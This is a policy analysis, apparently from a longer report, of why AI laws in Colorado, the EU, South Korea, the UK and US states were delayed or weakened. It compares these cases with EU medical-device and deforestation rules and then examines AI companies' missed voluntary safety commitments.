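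According to Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 26-189 Fiscal Note* (2026), the federal court ordered Weiser on 27 April not to start enforcing the law, or any law amending it, until he had finished his rules and the court had issued its decision. Legislators introduced the replacement four days later, which makes the lawsuit look like the cause.

But the main idea was older, since the rewrite that collapsed in August 2025 already focused on disclosure. The law firm Reed Smith's *SB 26-189 Colorado legislature kicks off CAIA rewrite race* (2026) reports that supporters of the replacement told senators Polis's working group had spent six months on it, so the group probably started in the autumn, before the executive order. The group's proposed bill, *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision Making Technology in Consequential Decisions* (Colorado AI Policy Working Group, 2026), dates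 from March and would already have repealed and replaced the 2024 provisions.

Federal pressure may still have affected the terms. Anyone who wanted to keep the duty to prevent discrimination was by then defending the part of the law that the executive order had singled out. After 27 April, rejecting the replacement would have left Colorado with a law that its attorney general could not enforce for the time being.

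### What the replacement removed

In both laws, a "developer" makes an AI system and a "deployer" uses it to make decisions about people.

| Duty | 2024 law | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination | Developers and deployers | Removed |
| Risk management programme | Deployers | Removed |
| Impact assessments | Deployers, before use and at least once a year | Removed |
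| Reporting discrimination to the attorney general | Required | Removed |
| Information from developers for deployers | Required | Required |
| Explaining an adverse decision | Required | Required within 30 days |
| Chance to fix a violation before the state sues | Not guaranteed | 60 days' notice until 2030, where a fix is possible |

Companies must still obey existing discrimination laws, and the replacement sets out how courts should divide fault between developers and deployers. People can also ask to correct wrong data and have a human reconsider an adverse decision. Morrison Foerster (2026), a law firm, describes the change as a move from a comprehensive governance framework to a disclosure-based approach.

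A shortage of time does not explain the removals, because a later date would have given agencies and companies enough time to prepare impact assessments. A shortage of money explains some of them, since assessments are a yearly expense and state agencies would have had to do them too. But legislators could have exempted the agencies, or small organisations, and kept the duty for large companies.

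The removal of the duty of care is even harder to attribute to a lack of capacity. The duty mainly determines who is responsible when a system discriminates, which is the issue that ended the August negotiations. Its removal is most consistent with industry influence, though legislators may also have come to think the duty was unworkable or unlikely to survive a court challenge.

The amending bill that failed in the spring of 2025 would have delayed most requirements to 1 January 2027, according to Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 25-318 Fiscal Note* (2025). It would have dropped the duty to report discrimination, but kept the ban on algorithmic discrimination and expanded what impact assessments had to cover. After another year of argument, the replacement set the same start date for most of the law but imposed far fewer duties.

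### A compromise made under pressure

The working group's supporters describe the replacement as a hard-won compromise that amendments could undo. Consumer and civil rights advocates supported it. Witnesses from the ACLU of Colorado, the Colorado Cross-Disability Coalition and the Community Economic Defense Project testified in favour, according to the Colorado General Assembly's hearing summary (2026). Their support is hard to reconcile with the idea that technology companies simply dictated the text. Critics note that the governor appointed the group and that it negotiated "behind closed doors", in the words of the Denver newspaper Westword (2026).

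An advocacy group can support a compromise even if it prefers the original law. Suppose a group values the 2024 law at 10 and the replacement at 4. It should support the replacement if it thinks the old law has less than a 40 per cent chance of ever being enforced. By May 2026 the old law faced a sceptical governor, a critical attorney general, a federal lawsuit and a court order, so such a low estimate would have been reasonable. The advocates' support is good evidence that they thought the replacement was the best deal they could get. It is weaker evidence that industry had little influence, because industry pressure had helped to reduce the old law's chances.

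The short timetable also discouraged objections. Sponsors introduced the bill on 1 May, and the session was due to end on the 13th. After the August delay, Greenberg Traurig, another law firm, had warned that a rewrite in the 2026 session would leave little time for rules and preparation before 30 June (*Colorado Delays Comprehensive AI Law with Further Changes Anticipated*, 2025). Polis signed the replacement 47 days before that date. By then another postponement was hard to avoid, but the shortage of time came from political decisions, including the August decision to postpone the law by only five months.

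### Are the new rules ready?

The attorney general must adopt rules by 1 January 2027 on what companies must tell people after an adverse decision and how human review should work. Legislative staff first estimated that this would take 0.8 of a post and $100,403. A day later, after the Department of Law had lowered its own estimate, Colorado Joint Budget Committee Staff's *SB26-189 JBC Staff Fiscal Analysis* (2026) reduced the figures to 0.4 of a post and $46,190.

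The department filed a full draft on 11 August, 89 days after Polis signed the law. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* promised a revised draft by 23 September. Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce dates that draft to 6 October in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules* (2026), so it seems to have been about two weeks late. The public hearing was due on 26 October. There was no public sign of final rules by late November, although on 20 November Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) still gave 1 January as the start date.

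A two-week slip on an intermediate draft is minor. The department also chose to write rules for a separate law on chatbots, though that law did not require any. An office badly short of staff would probably not have volunteered for this.

The pace also suggests that the department could have written some rules for the 2024 law in the 20 months before its original start date. But that law had more duties to clarify, and officials had little reason to finish rules for a law they expected the legislature to change.

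Business groups are already asking for more time. Crenshaw wants companies to have at least 12 months after the final rules come out, or else a grace period or staged dates. The attorney general has offered only to focus enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. Crenshaw objects that this promise is vague and wouldn't bind later decisions. The complaint is reasonable, because companies may see the final rules only weeks before they have to follow them. But selective enforcement is also an easy stopgap that we would expect from an official who wants the law to start on time. Consumer groups asked for stronger rules, according to EPIC.

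Enforcement may not begin in January even if the rules are finished. The April court order, which also covers laws that amend the 2024 law, requires a ruling in the xAI case as well as completed rules. EPIC thinks the replacement may have made some or all of xAI's claims moot, because it removed many of the provisions the company was challenging.

### How likely each cause is

Two clues are the most useful for judging whether the August postponement came from lack of capacity or industry influence. One is that the talks broke down over liability. I would put the probability of that at 0.6 if industry pressure contributed to the delay and 0.2 if it did not.

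 The legislature also added no money for the agencies, which has a probability of perhaps 0.3 if a shortage contributed and 0.6 if it did not. Starting from 25 per cent for each explanation gives:

| Explanation | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity alone | 0.25 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.015 | 8% |
| Influence alone | 0.25 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.09 | 50% |
| Both | 0.25 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.045 | 25% |
| Neither | 0.25 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.03 | 17% |

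Based on these two clues, there is a 75 per cent chance that industry pressure contributed to the delay and a 33 per cent chance that a shortage did. "Neither" includes the possibility that Polis's own doubts were enough to cause it. The sponsors' accounts and the industry's satisfaction with the outcome raise the chance that industry pressure contributed to about 85 per cent. Without that pressure, the chance that the law would have started in February 2026 is only about 50 per cent, because Polis had wanted changes since 2024 and controlled the session's agenda.

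There is about a 90 per cent chance that industry pressure contributed to the removal of duties in 2026, about a 60 per cent chance that federal pressure did, and about a 5 per cent chance that a shortage of staff or money was the main reason. The six extra months have a separate explanation, since any replacement passed in May would have needed a later start. In the EU, by contrast, unfinished groundwork almost certainly contributed to the decision to delay.

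Whether this was regulatory capture in the narrow sense depends partly on whether the 2024 law served the public better than its replacement. The main changes since 2024 have favoured business, but Weiser, whose job is to protect consumers, also thought the original law needed fixing.

Several records could overturn these estimates:

- **The budget office's calculations.** An agency-by-agency estimate from before the business leaders' letter would make a shortage a much more likely cause of the August delay.
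- **The draft deal of 24 August 2025, and messages about its collapse.** If consumer groups or lawyers' associations had withdrawn first, the case for technology companies' influence would be much weaker.
- **The working group's earlier drafts.** The March draft is labelled "Version: KILO", which suggests ten earlier versions if the group followed the radio alphabet. If the duty of care disappeared only after the executive order, federal pressure would deserve more of the blame.
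- **Lobbying registrations and private submissions on the 2026 bill.** These could show whether technology companies asked for the removals or whether the governor's office proposed them first.

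## Comparing jurisdictions and other delayed laws

Colorado and the EU both postponed broad rules on AI in hiring, lending and similar areas, but only the EU was waiting for technical standards. A broad AI law can therefore be delayed even when it isn't waiting for standards. The comparison is much less useful for judging how much missing standards contributed to the EU's delay, because Colorado differs from the EU in many other ways.

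### Two ways to compare

In *A System of Logic* (1843), John Stuart Mill described the two standard ways to compare cases. An investigator can compare places that are alike in most respects but had different outcomes and look for what else differed, or compare unlike places that had the same outcome and look for what they share.

California is a good comparison because the same state reached different outcomes a year apart. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a safety bill for developers of the most capable models. In September 2025 he signed SB 53, which had the same sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, and covered much the same companies. The main difference was what the two bills required.

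The EU and Colorado both delayed their AI laws, although they have different legal systems and only the EU has to coordinate 27 national governments. Both laws covered a great many companies that merely use AI, which suggests that broad laws are more likely to be delayed. But both also faced heavy lobbying, criticism from the Trump administration and second thoughts among political leaders.

A fair comparison has to hold at least five things constant, or allow for them:

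- **Scope.** A law for a dozen model developers is easier to start than one for every employer that screens job applicants with software.
- **Dependence on standards.** A rule that companies can follow by publishing a document does not need a committee to finish first.
- **The regulator's size.** What matters is its staff relative to the job, as with the AI Office.
- **Lobbying.** The investigator needs to know what companies asked for as well as how many lobbyists they hired.
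- **Outside pressure.** American states face the federal government, and other countries face the United States.

With only a few cases, an irrelevant factor can easily seem to explain everything. Suppose two of four laws started on time, and an investigator checks all four against five irrelevant yes-or-no factors, each as random as a coin toss. Each factor has a 1 in 8 chance of perfectly separating the on-time laws from the late ones, in either direction. The chance that at least one of the five does so is 1 − (7/8)⁵, or about 49 per cent. With eight laws, evenly split, it falls to about 4 per cent, but real factors are not independent. Narrow laws tend to need fewer officials and to attract less opposition, so adding more narrow laws doesn't reveal whether staffing or opposition matters.

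The sociologist Stanley Lieberson also objected in *Small N's and Big Conclusions* (1991) that Mill's methods work only if a cause always produces its effect and the investigator has measured everything correctly. If lobbying only makes a delay more likely, a single heavily lobbied law that starts on time does not show that lobbying has no effect. Mill himself doubted that his methods could settle questions about society.

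### AI laws and their dates

| Law | Position in early December 2026 | Official reason for delay | Who carries it out | What companies wanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Started on time in January 2026, with fines suspended for at least a year | Companies need time to adapt | Science ministry | Many wanted more time or clearer definitions |
| UK law on the most powerful models | Promised in 2024, no bill yet | Has changed, most recently to the risk of losing access to models | No regulator, but a testing institute with over 100 technical experts | Views differ, and OpenAI and Anthropic have asked for regulation |
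| California's SB 53 | Started on time in January 2026 | None | Emergency services office and attorney general | Anthropic supported it, some trade associations opposed it |
| New York's RAISE Act | Due on 1 January 2027, registration open | None since the governor signed it | New office in the financial regulator | Changes before signature |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Due on 1 January 2027, audits from 2028 | None | State officials and, later, independent auditors | OpenAI has asked for similar duties nationally |
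| EU high-risk rules | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | Missing standards and authorities | Mainly national authorities | A delay, though they disagreed about its form |
| Colorado's 2024 law | Postponed, then replaced by a weaker law due in January 2027 | Cost, and a need for changes | Attorney general | Less liability and fewer duties |

Only South Korea and California have reached their original start dates with their laws intact. The start dates in New York and Illinois are still a few weeks away, so it is too early to count those laws as successes.

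### South Korea: a date kept, with fines suspended

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. Like the EU's law, it covers many sectors. Companies must tell people when they are interacting with certain AI systems, label some AI-generated content and manage the risks of "high-impact" AI in areas such as health care, hiring and lending.

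In 2025 a member of South Korea's National Assembly proposed suspending the duties on high-impact AI for three years, but the Assembly let them start. The science ministry announced that it would generally impose no fines for at least the first year. The EU could have used the same kind of stopgap.

Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, has called the approach a useful reference for other countries, according to the Korean news report *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"* (심, 2026). Praise from a regulated company shows that it finds the first year acceptable, which could mean that the ministry designed the start well or that it required very little of companies.

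Arguments over the Act continued after the suspension. *South Korea Passes World’s First AI Laws* (Bordoloi, 2026) described the Act as a bold first step that might also stifle AI development. Six months after the Act took effect, companies were still worried about how to tell whether a system counts as high-impact, the newspaper Edaily reported in *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026). By then the Assembly had amended the law for other purposes, requiring public bodies to consider AI products first when buying and supporting people who have difficulty using AI. It was also working on further bills to promote the industry.

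Comparing South Korea with the EU gives some support to the official European explanation. The Korean ministry wrote its own guidelines, so it did not have to wait for a standards committee, and it kept to its schedule. However, the maximum Korean fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), while breaching the EU's high-risk rules can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Companies had far less reason to fight the Korean law, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of standards from that of smaller penalties.

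The suspension is also easy to extend. Postponing the Act would take a vote in the Assembly, but the ministry announced "at least" a year without fines and can extend that period by doing nothing. Checking whether South Korea kept its promise therefore means looking for the first fine or formal investigation as well as the start date.

### The United Kingdom: a bill that never appeared

The Labour Party's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". In that July's King's Speech, which sets out a government's legislative plans, the new Labour government said only that it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". Jones (2026) quotes both in *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill* and notes that the May 2026 speech did not mention an AI bill.

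People had expected a draft bill between those speeches, by the end of 2024, according to Computer Weekly's opinion piece *The upcoming King’s Speech*. Some 20 months after the first speech, the piece complained that there was still no bill and no consultation.

The British government's reasons for delaying its AI bill have changed, while the delay has continued. In February 2025 The Guardian reported that ministers were holding the bill back partly to stay in line with the Trump administration, and that June it reported that they wanted a more comprehensive bill, which would take longer. In October 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that Britain lacked the energy and data centres to build superintelligence, and that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a leading language model there. Breese (2026), in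 *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, quotes a technology lawyer, John Buyers, who said Narayan was overstating the law. Developers may be sued for training on unlicensed material, but this is not a ban on developing models.

In December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, gave another reason. He told the BBC that Britain could lose access to the most advanced models if it passed a law, and that no single country could pass such a law. Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, reports that Reynolds also opposed a legal requirement for independent testing before release.

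#### Was Britain short of capacity?

A shortage of expertise is unlikely to explain Britain's delay. The AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, has more than a hundred technical experts, according to Narayan's (2026) speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*. Few regulators could start with so much knowledge of the technology. Narayan also promised to "legislate wherever necessary", and recalled that Britain's early laws against child labour achieved little until the state hired factory inspectors. That is a good argument for building capacity, but it doesn't explain why a government that already has the experts should not write the law.

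The institute does lack legal powers. A House of Commons committee says in *Guardrails for growth* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026) that the institute is not a regulator, and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to models before release or disclosure of incidents. The committee lists ten gaps in the country's protection, including the lack of any power to stop a release. Most of these gaps exist because there is no law, so they cannot explain why there isn't one.

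The manifesto sentence that promised to regulate the most powerful models also promised to ban the creation of sexually explicit deepfakes. The government has passed a ban on using AI to create intimate images without consent, but not the rules on powerful models, although both depended on the same ministers and parliamentary timetable. The ban was simpler and more popular, as it was in the EU, but its passage makes a general shortage of parliamentary time a less convincing excuse.

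#### Companies, Washington or a change of mind

Peter Kyle met Microsoft, Meta, Google and Amazon within three months of becoming technology secretary, according to a Times report cited by Computing's *IT Essentials*. The companies had plenty of access, but any new technology secretary would probably meet them, and the list doesn't show what they asked for.

By October 2026, two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, had used a session in Parliament to urge British lawmakers to regulate AI, according to InternetUA's *OpenAI та Anthropic закликали британських законодавців регулювати ШІ* (2026), which relays a report by Wired. A company can support regulation in general while opposing a particular duty, so this is weak evidence of either company's position on any actual bill. But it does count against the idea that the whole industry was still demanding that Britain pass no AI rules.

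Reynolds's explanation suggests a different kind of influence. The Guardian, as Constantin notes, reported that officials feared the institute could lose its early access to American tools if a new regulator were created. That access depends on the companies' goodwill, so the government has a reason not to upset them even if they never make a threat, and that reason grows stronger as the institute becomes more useful. If the American government restricted access, that would be foreign pressure rather than industry influence. Public statements don't make clear whether ministers are worried about the companies or the American government.

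The fear that binding rules would make AI companies abandon the British market has some basis, but it may be exaggerated. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell their models in California and the EU, which both have binding rules for them. However, those markets are harder to abandon than Britain's, and California is also the companies' home. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee, argues that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

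The government's actions weaken its claim that one country cannot act alone. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, on 19 October 2026 it tabled an amendment to a cyber security bill that would help it investigate how AI-related security incidents happen. Elle Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, thinks the clause would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. If so, the government was seeking some of the powers it later described as beyond any single country. It was able to propose them through an existing bill, though the details will depend on later rules and a consultation with industry.

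The change of prime minister from Keir Starmer to Andy Burnham in 2026 cannot explain a delay that began under Starmer. I put the chance that the bill is missing mainly because ministers worried about how American companies or the American government would react at about 65 per cent, and the chance that the main reason was a lack of staff or expertise at perhaps 10 per cent. Most of the remaining probability is that ministers simply came to think the law unnecessary. A draft of the bill from late 2024, with a note on why ministers shelved it, would be better evidence than all of their later statements.

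### California, New York and Illinois: weaker laws that start on time

The three American laws apply to a few large developers. California's SB 53 requires them to publish safety frameworks, report critical safety incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act requires similar frameworks from developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue but allows only 72 hours to report an incident, according to The Paypers's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois adds annual independent audits, which no state had required before, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

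New York and Illinois both signed their laws after President Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws, and SB 53 still took effect on time three weeks after the order. So federal hostility alone was not enough to stop a state law. It may have mattered more in Colorado, where Trump criticised the state's law by name in the order and xAI and the Justice Department went to court over it.

Lobbying seems to have affected these laws mainly while they were still bills, before any start date could be delayed. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, would have required developers to be able to shut down their models, take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, and undergo independent audits. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed it. SB 53 is mostly about disclosure, and legislators removed an audit requirement from it before the final vote. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, but trade associations such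 as the Chamber of Progress opposed even this version.

Newsom also had his own objections to SB 1047, mainly that it regulated models by their size and cost regardless of how people used them. He then asked a group of academics for advice, and SB 53 drew on their report. SB 53's weaker content is therefore consistent with industry influence, expert advice or both. The loss of the audits is easier to attribute to industry, because private auditors would have done most of the work, so the state would have needed few extra staff.

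New York's case is clearer because there are two versions of the same bill. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have taken effect 90 days after the governor signed it. It allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to change it. The changes cut the maximum fine for a first violation to $1 million, removed the prohibition, and moved the effective date to January 2027, about nine months later than under the 90-day rule.

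Counting from the governor's signature would show no delay in New York, so an investigator should compare the final law with the version the legislature first passed and with later amendments. Companies had lobbied for changes, and the new text was much closer to California's law. A wish for consistency would explain much of the rewriting but not the later start date, because companies had to follow California's law from January 2026.

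#### Little work for the state, or little resistance

Disclosure laws may take effect on schedule because they need few officials or because companies accept them. The laws in the three states have both advantages, so comparing them cannot show which one explains the timing. Cases from elsewhere help by adding laws that have only one of these advantages, or neither.

| | Companies mostly accept the rule | Companies resist it |
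|---|---|---|
| **Needs little official groundwork** | California's SB 53: on time | The EU's AI literacy duty: on time, later weakened |
| **Needs a lot of groundwork** | EU standards for cement and radio equipment: late | The EU's high-risk rules: late and partly weakened |

The bottom row suggests heavy groundwork can delay a rule even when industry wants it. The top row suggests resistance to a simple rule weakens its content more often than it delays the rule, but it has only one example on each side. Colorado's duty of care doesn't fit the pattern neatly, because it needed little groundwork, yet companies' resistance first delayed it and then led to its removal.

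Whether a company accepts a rule may also depend on what it already does. Large developers were publishing safety frameworks voluntarily before SB 53 made the practice compulsory. In September 2026 OpenAI went further and asked Congress for mandatory testing protocols, independent assessment, incident reporting and mandatory pre-release evaluations (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). A single national law may suit a large company better than a different one in each state, and the company risks little by asking Congress for one if Congress is unlikely to act. Still, OpenAI's request included independent assessment, which legislators had removed from SB 53.

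The Illinois audits will be a better test than anything so far of whether lack of capacity or industry influence delays the rules. They need enough qualified auditors by 2028, and companies will have to open their work to outsiders. If the date slips because there are too few auditors, there should be evidence that developers tried to hire them well beforehand. The EU has already had a very similar experience with medical devices.

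### Medical devices: a real shortage and repeated extensions

The EU adopted its Medical Devices Regulation in 2017, after a French company sold breast implants filled with industrial silicone. It was due to apply from May 2020, but legislators postponed it to May 2021 because of the pandemic. They also allowed devices with certificates under the old rules to stay on sale until May 2024 at the latest.

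Makers of all but the simplest devices must get their new certificates from a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has approved to check products. Each body had to qualify again under the new law, and fewer did so than expected. By early 2023 the EU had 36.

In its proposal for a longer transition, the Commission reported that about 23,000 old certificates were still due to expire. By October 2022, manufacturers had submitted 8,120 applications for new certificates, and notified bodies had issued 1,990. Hospitals could have lost devices they needed. In March 2023, the EU extended the transition to December 2027 for the riskiest devices and December 2028 for most others.

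The same figures show that notified bodies were only part of the problem, because manufacturers had not yet submitted all their applications. If each old certificate needed one new application, manufacturers had yet to apply to replace nearly two-thirds of the old certificates. The true share was probably lower, because one application can replace several certificates and companies planned to withdraw some products. Team-NB, an association of notified bodies, had long complained that manufacturers were applying late and with incomplete files. Manufacturers answered that the process was slow, expensive and unpredictable, which may have been why many waited.

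Legislators took account of both explanations. A manufacturer got the extra time only if it applied to a notified body by May 2024 and signed a contract with one by September. These earlier deadlines gave companies less reason to wait for another extension. The AI Omnibus has no such conditions, so a company that does nothing until late 2027 gets as much extra time as one that starts preparing immediately.

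The extra time helped. The number of notified bodies rose to about 50, and by late 2024 they had issued several times as many certificates as two years earlier. We would expect this if a lack of capacity had been a main cause of the delay. But in 2024 the EU also gave a second extension to makers of diagnostic tests, which fall under a companion law. In December 2025 the Commission proposed lighter requirements for both devices and tests, including an end to the automatic expiry of certificates after five years.

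Even a shortage that everyone accepted as real was followed by pressure to cut the rules. Some of the cuts would directly ease the shortage, since notified bodies have less work if certificates last longer. But manufacturers had also been asking for lighter rules for years, and the bottleneck gave them a strong argument. Whatever its cause, a long delay can turn the original problem into an argument against the law itself.

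### Deforestation: a new reason each year

The EU's Deforestation Regulation, adopted in 2023, requires companies that sell cattle products, cocoa, coffee, palm oil, rubber, soya or wood to show that the goods do not come from recently cleared land. They file a statement, usually with the coordinates of the plots, in the Commission's online system. Large and medium-sized companies were due to start complying on 30 December 2024.

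| When | Official reason | Result for large and medium companies |
|---|---|---|
| October to December 2024 | Companies and trading partners needed more time | Postponed to 30 December 2025 |
| September 2025 | The IT system could be overloaded | Commission announces plan for another year's delay |
| October 2025 | The system could cope if fewer companies filed statements | Commission proposes to keep the date, with six months before enforcement |
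| December 2025 | Companies and the IT system needed more time | Postponed to 30 December 2026 |

The Commission made the first proposal less than three months before the law was due to start, and published detailed guidance for companies on the same day. Companies therefore had some basis for saying they were not ready. The extra year did produce some of the missing groundwork. The IT system opened in December 2024, and the Commission classified countries by risk the following May.

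In September 2025, the environment commissioner, Jessika Roswall, announced that the system was likely to receive far more statements than the Commission had planned for. Environmental groups found it hard to believe that the EU would suspend a major law for a second year over computer capacity. Some large buyers, including Nestlé and Ferrero, also opposed another delay because they had already spent money tracing their supplies. Timber and farming groups, several national governments and exporting countries wanted more time or fewer duties. In August, the EU had promised the United States that it would address American producers' concerns about the law.

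Four weeks later, the Commission proposed avoiding the delay for larger companies by requiring a full statement only from the business that first places a product on the market. This would greatly reduce the load on the system. A capacity shortage that a change in paperwork could fix was not a strong reason to postpone the whole law for a year. Officials may have only just worked out the solution, but they had been running the system for ten months.

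Parliament and the Council accepted the simpler paperwork but still postponed the law by a year. They also removed printed products such as books and newspapers from its scope, and told the Commission to review the burden on companies by April 2026, eight months before the new start date. The IT problem could explain the simpler filing rules, but not why legislators needed a delay as well. The review, which was aimed at further simplification, also gave companies a reason to put off spending on compliance.

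There is about an 85 per cent chance that the IT system would have struggled under the original rules, but only about a 25 per cent chance that legislators would have postponed the law again for that reason alone. It is harder to say which of the other pressures mattered most, because industry was divided and national governments had forests, farmers and trade relations to consider.

### Patterns and single cases

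The most consistent finding is that delayed laws rarely stay the same. Colorado postponed its law and then replaced it, the EU narrowed its high-risk rules as it postponed them, and the second postponement of the deforestation law removed some duties. For medical devices, the Commission had proposed cuts by the end of 2025. Three of these four cases come from the EU within about a year, during a general campaign to simplify its laws, so together they are closer to two independent observations.

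The delayed laws used for comparison are well known because they went wrong. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, began to apply on schedule in May 2018, although many national governments had not finished the legislation meant to accompany it. A list of famous delays omits cases like this and makes further delay look more inevitable than it is.

Official reasons also often seem to be true but incomplete. The AI standards were late, there were too few notified bodies, and the deforestation system probably had too little capacity. In each case the shortage explains a delay better than it explains the cuts. The United Kingdom is an exception because its government has barely claimed a shortage.

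Other patterns depend on a single case. South Korea is the only example here of a broad AI law starting on time with its fines suspended, and it is not yet clear whether officials will go on to impose them. California is the only example of a narrow disclosure law for AI developers taking effect on schedule. Only for medical devices did legislators give companies extra time on the condition that they met earlier deadlines, and this worked well enough that it is surprising the EU did not try the same with AI.

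## Judging missed commitments by AI companies

An AI company that breaks a safety pledge often gains by doing so, and nobody has to lobby it, because it made the pledge and decides whether to keep it. When a law is late, an investigator can look for contact between the officials who chose the date and the firms that wanted it moved, but a company can change its mind internally and may leave no public trace.

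The possible explanations are therefore different. The company may have been unable to do what it promised. It may have been able to, but preferred to use the staff, computing power or time for products (commercial priority). It may have been willing to keep its promise only if its rivals did the same (competitive pressure). Or it may have changed the pledge because it came to think it was a mistake (a reasoned revision).

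| Explanation | What we would expect before the slip | What we would expect afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | Early warnings, failed attempts, requests for outside help | The product waits too, or the company keeps working and delivers late |
| Commercial priority | Staff and computing power go to products | The product ships on schedule and the safety work follows when convenient |
| Competitive pressure | Slips cluster around rivals' releases | The company keeps the pledge when it is ahead or when rivals match it |
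| Reasoned revision | Argument about the pledge before it becomes expensive | The company announces the change, explains it and offers something in return |

Commercial priority and competitive pressure are the hardest explanations to tell apart, because the product ships on time under both. The company's behavior when its rivals slow down would distinguish them, but there have been few chances to observe this so far.

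### What evidence a company leaves

The most accessible evidence comes from comparing the date of a safety document with the release date of the product it describes. Unlike an understaffed regulator, which usually cannot postpone the law, a company can postpone a product until it has finished its tests. A lack of time therefore does not fully excuse a company that releases the product anyway.

Staffing and computing budgets would be the best measure of a company's priorities, but companies rarely publish them. Departing staff sometimes provide some of this information. A safety researcher who resigns knows what the team asked for and what it got, but may have a grievance or a job with a competitor. A specific complaint, such as repeated refusals of computing time, is better evidence than a general one about company culture.

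The current wording of a commitment is worth comparing with archived copies. Revealing changes are often small. For example, a company may redefine the total used to calculate a percentage, or raise a threshold just as a model approaches it.

It also matters whether the company disclosed the missed commitment itself. In October 2024 Anthropic reported that it had finished its latest safety evaluations three days after its own three-month limit, and that some had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. These admissions, in a log that Anthropic (2026) still publishes, make the company's other reports somewhat more believable. But admitting to a three-day delay does the company little harm, and in the same update Anthropic doubled the limit to six months.

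### Scores on the White House commitments

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using phrases from the commitments. They looked for public evidence from each company up to the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator. They agreed 75.6 per cent of the time, and the whole team settled the rest.

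The average score was 53 per cent. The highest-scoring companies all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of advanced models.

| Group | Scores (per cent) | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Signed July 2023, Forum members | OpenAI 83, Anthropic 80, Google 77, Microsoft 73, Amazon 67, Meta 67 | 74 |
| Signed July 2023, not a member | Inflection 37 | 37 |
| Signed September 2023, not members | IBM 53, Nvidia 50, Salesforce 50, Palantir 47, Cohere 43, Scale AI 40, Adobe 37, Stability AI 37 | 45 |
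| Signed July 2024, not a member | Apple 13 | 13 |

Scores also varied widely between commitments. Companies averaged 92 per cent on labelling AI-generated content, 64 per cent on public reporting, 55 per cent on research into societal risks and 53 per cent on sharing information. They averaged about 35 per cent on each of three others: testing their models by attacking them, rewarding outsiders who find flaws, and using AI on society's greatest challenges. The lowest average was 23 per cent, for protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. (The study's abstract gives 17 per cent, which is the average if Palantir gets no credit for this commitment instead of full marks.)

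Wang and colleagues report that early signatories and Forum members both did better, but these are nearly the same finding, because six of the seven early signatories were in the Forum. The seventh, Inflection, scored below the average of the companies that signed two months later, so signing early does not seem to have helped by itself. Inflection may also be the best example on the list of a company that really lacked capacity, because Microsoft hired most of its staff in early 2024.

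A company's wealth explains little about its score. Apple and Nvidia were among the most valuable companies in the world, yet Anthropic, a far smaller company, scored much higher than both. Apple had only five months between signing and scoring, but Nvidia had more than a year. Forum members may have had more capacity of a specific kind, staff who already tested advanced models and wrote up the results. The researchers suspect that the commitments fitted the early signatories' ordinary business better.

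The scores for outside reporting of flaws are harder to excuse. Many software companies pay outsiders to find security problems, and extending such a scheme to AI needs no scientific breakthrough. Eight companies scored zero, including Apple, IBM and Nvidia. Companies that run such a scheme have good reason to advertise it, so these eight are unlikely to be running one in secret.

Secrecy is a serious problem for judging most other commitments, because the study scores what companies disclosed, not what they did. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly. A company that guards its model weights well but doesn't disclose how would score zero on security. Scores can also be too high, since companies that made no audio or image models got full marks for labelling audio and images. The scores also can't show whether a pledge led a company to do anything it wasn't already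 doing.

For the *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, asked seven outside experts to grade nine companies on evidence up to 3 June 2026. On a scale where 4 is an A, Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28, Google DeepMind 2.01 and Meta 1.32. Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral all scored below 1.

The same three companies lead both scorecards, but the scorecards rely mainly on public information, so they could share the same mistake. The index also gives credit for answering the institute's own survey. The five companies that answered took the top five places, perhaps because careful companies are more willing to answer or because their answers earned them credit. As for capacity, xAI and Alibaba are much richer than Mistral, but their grades are only slightly better.

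### The frameworks promised in Seoul

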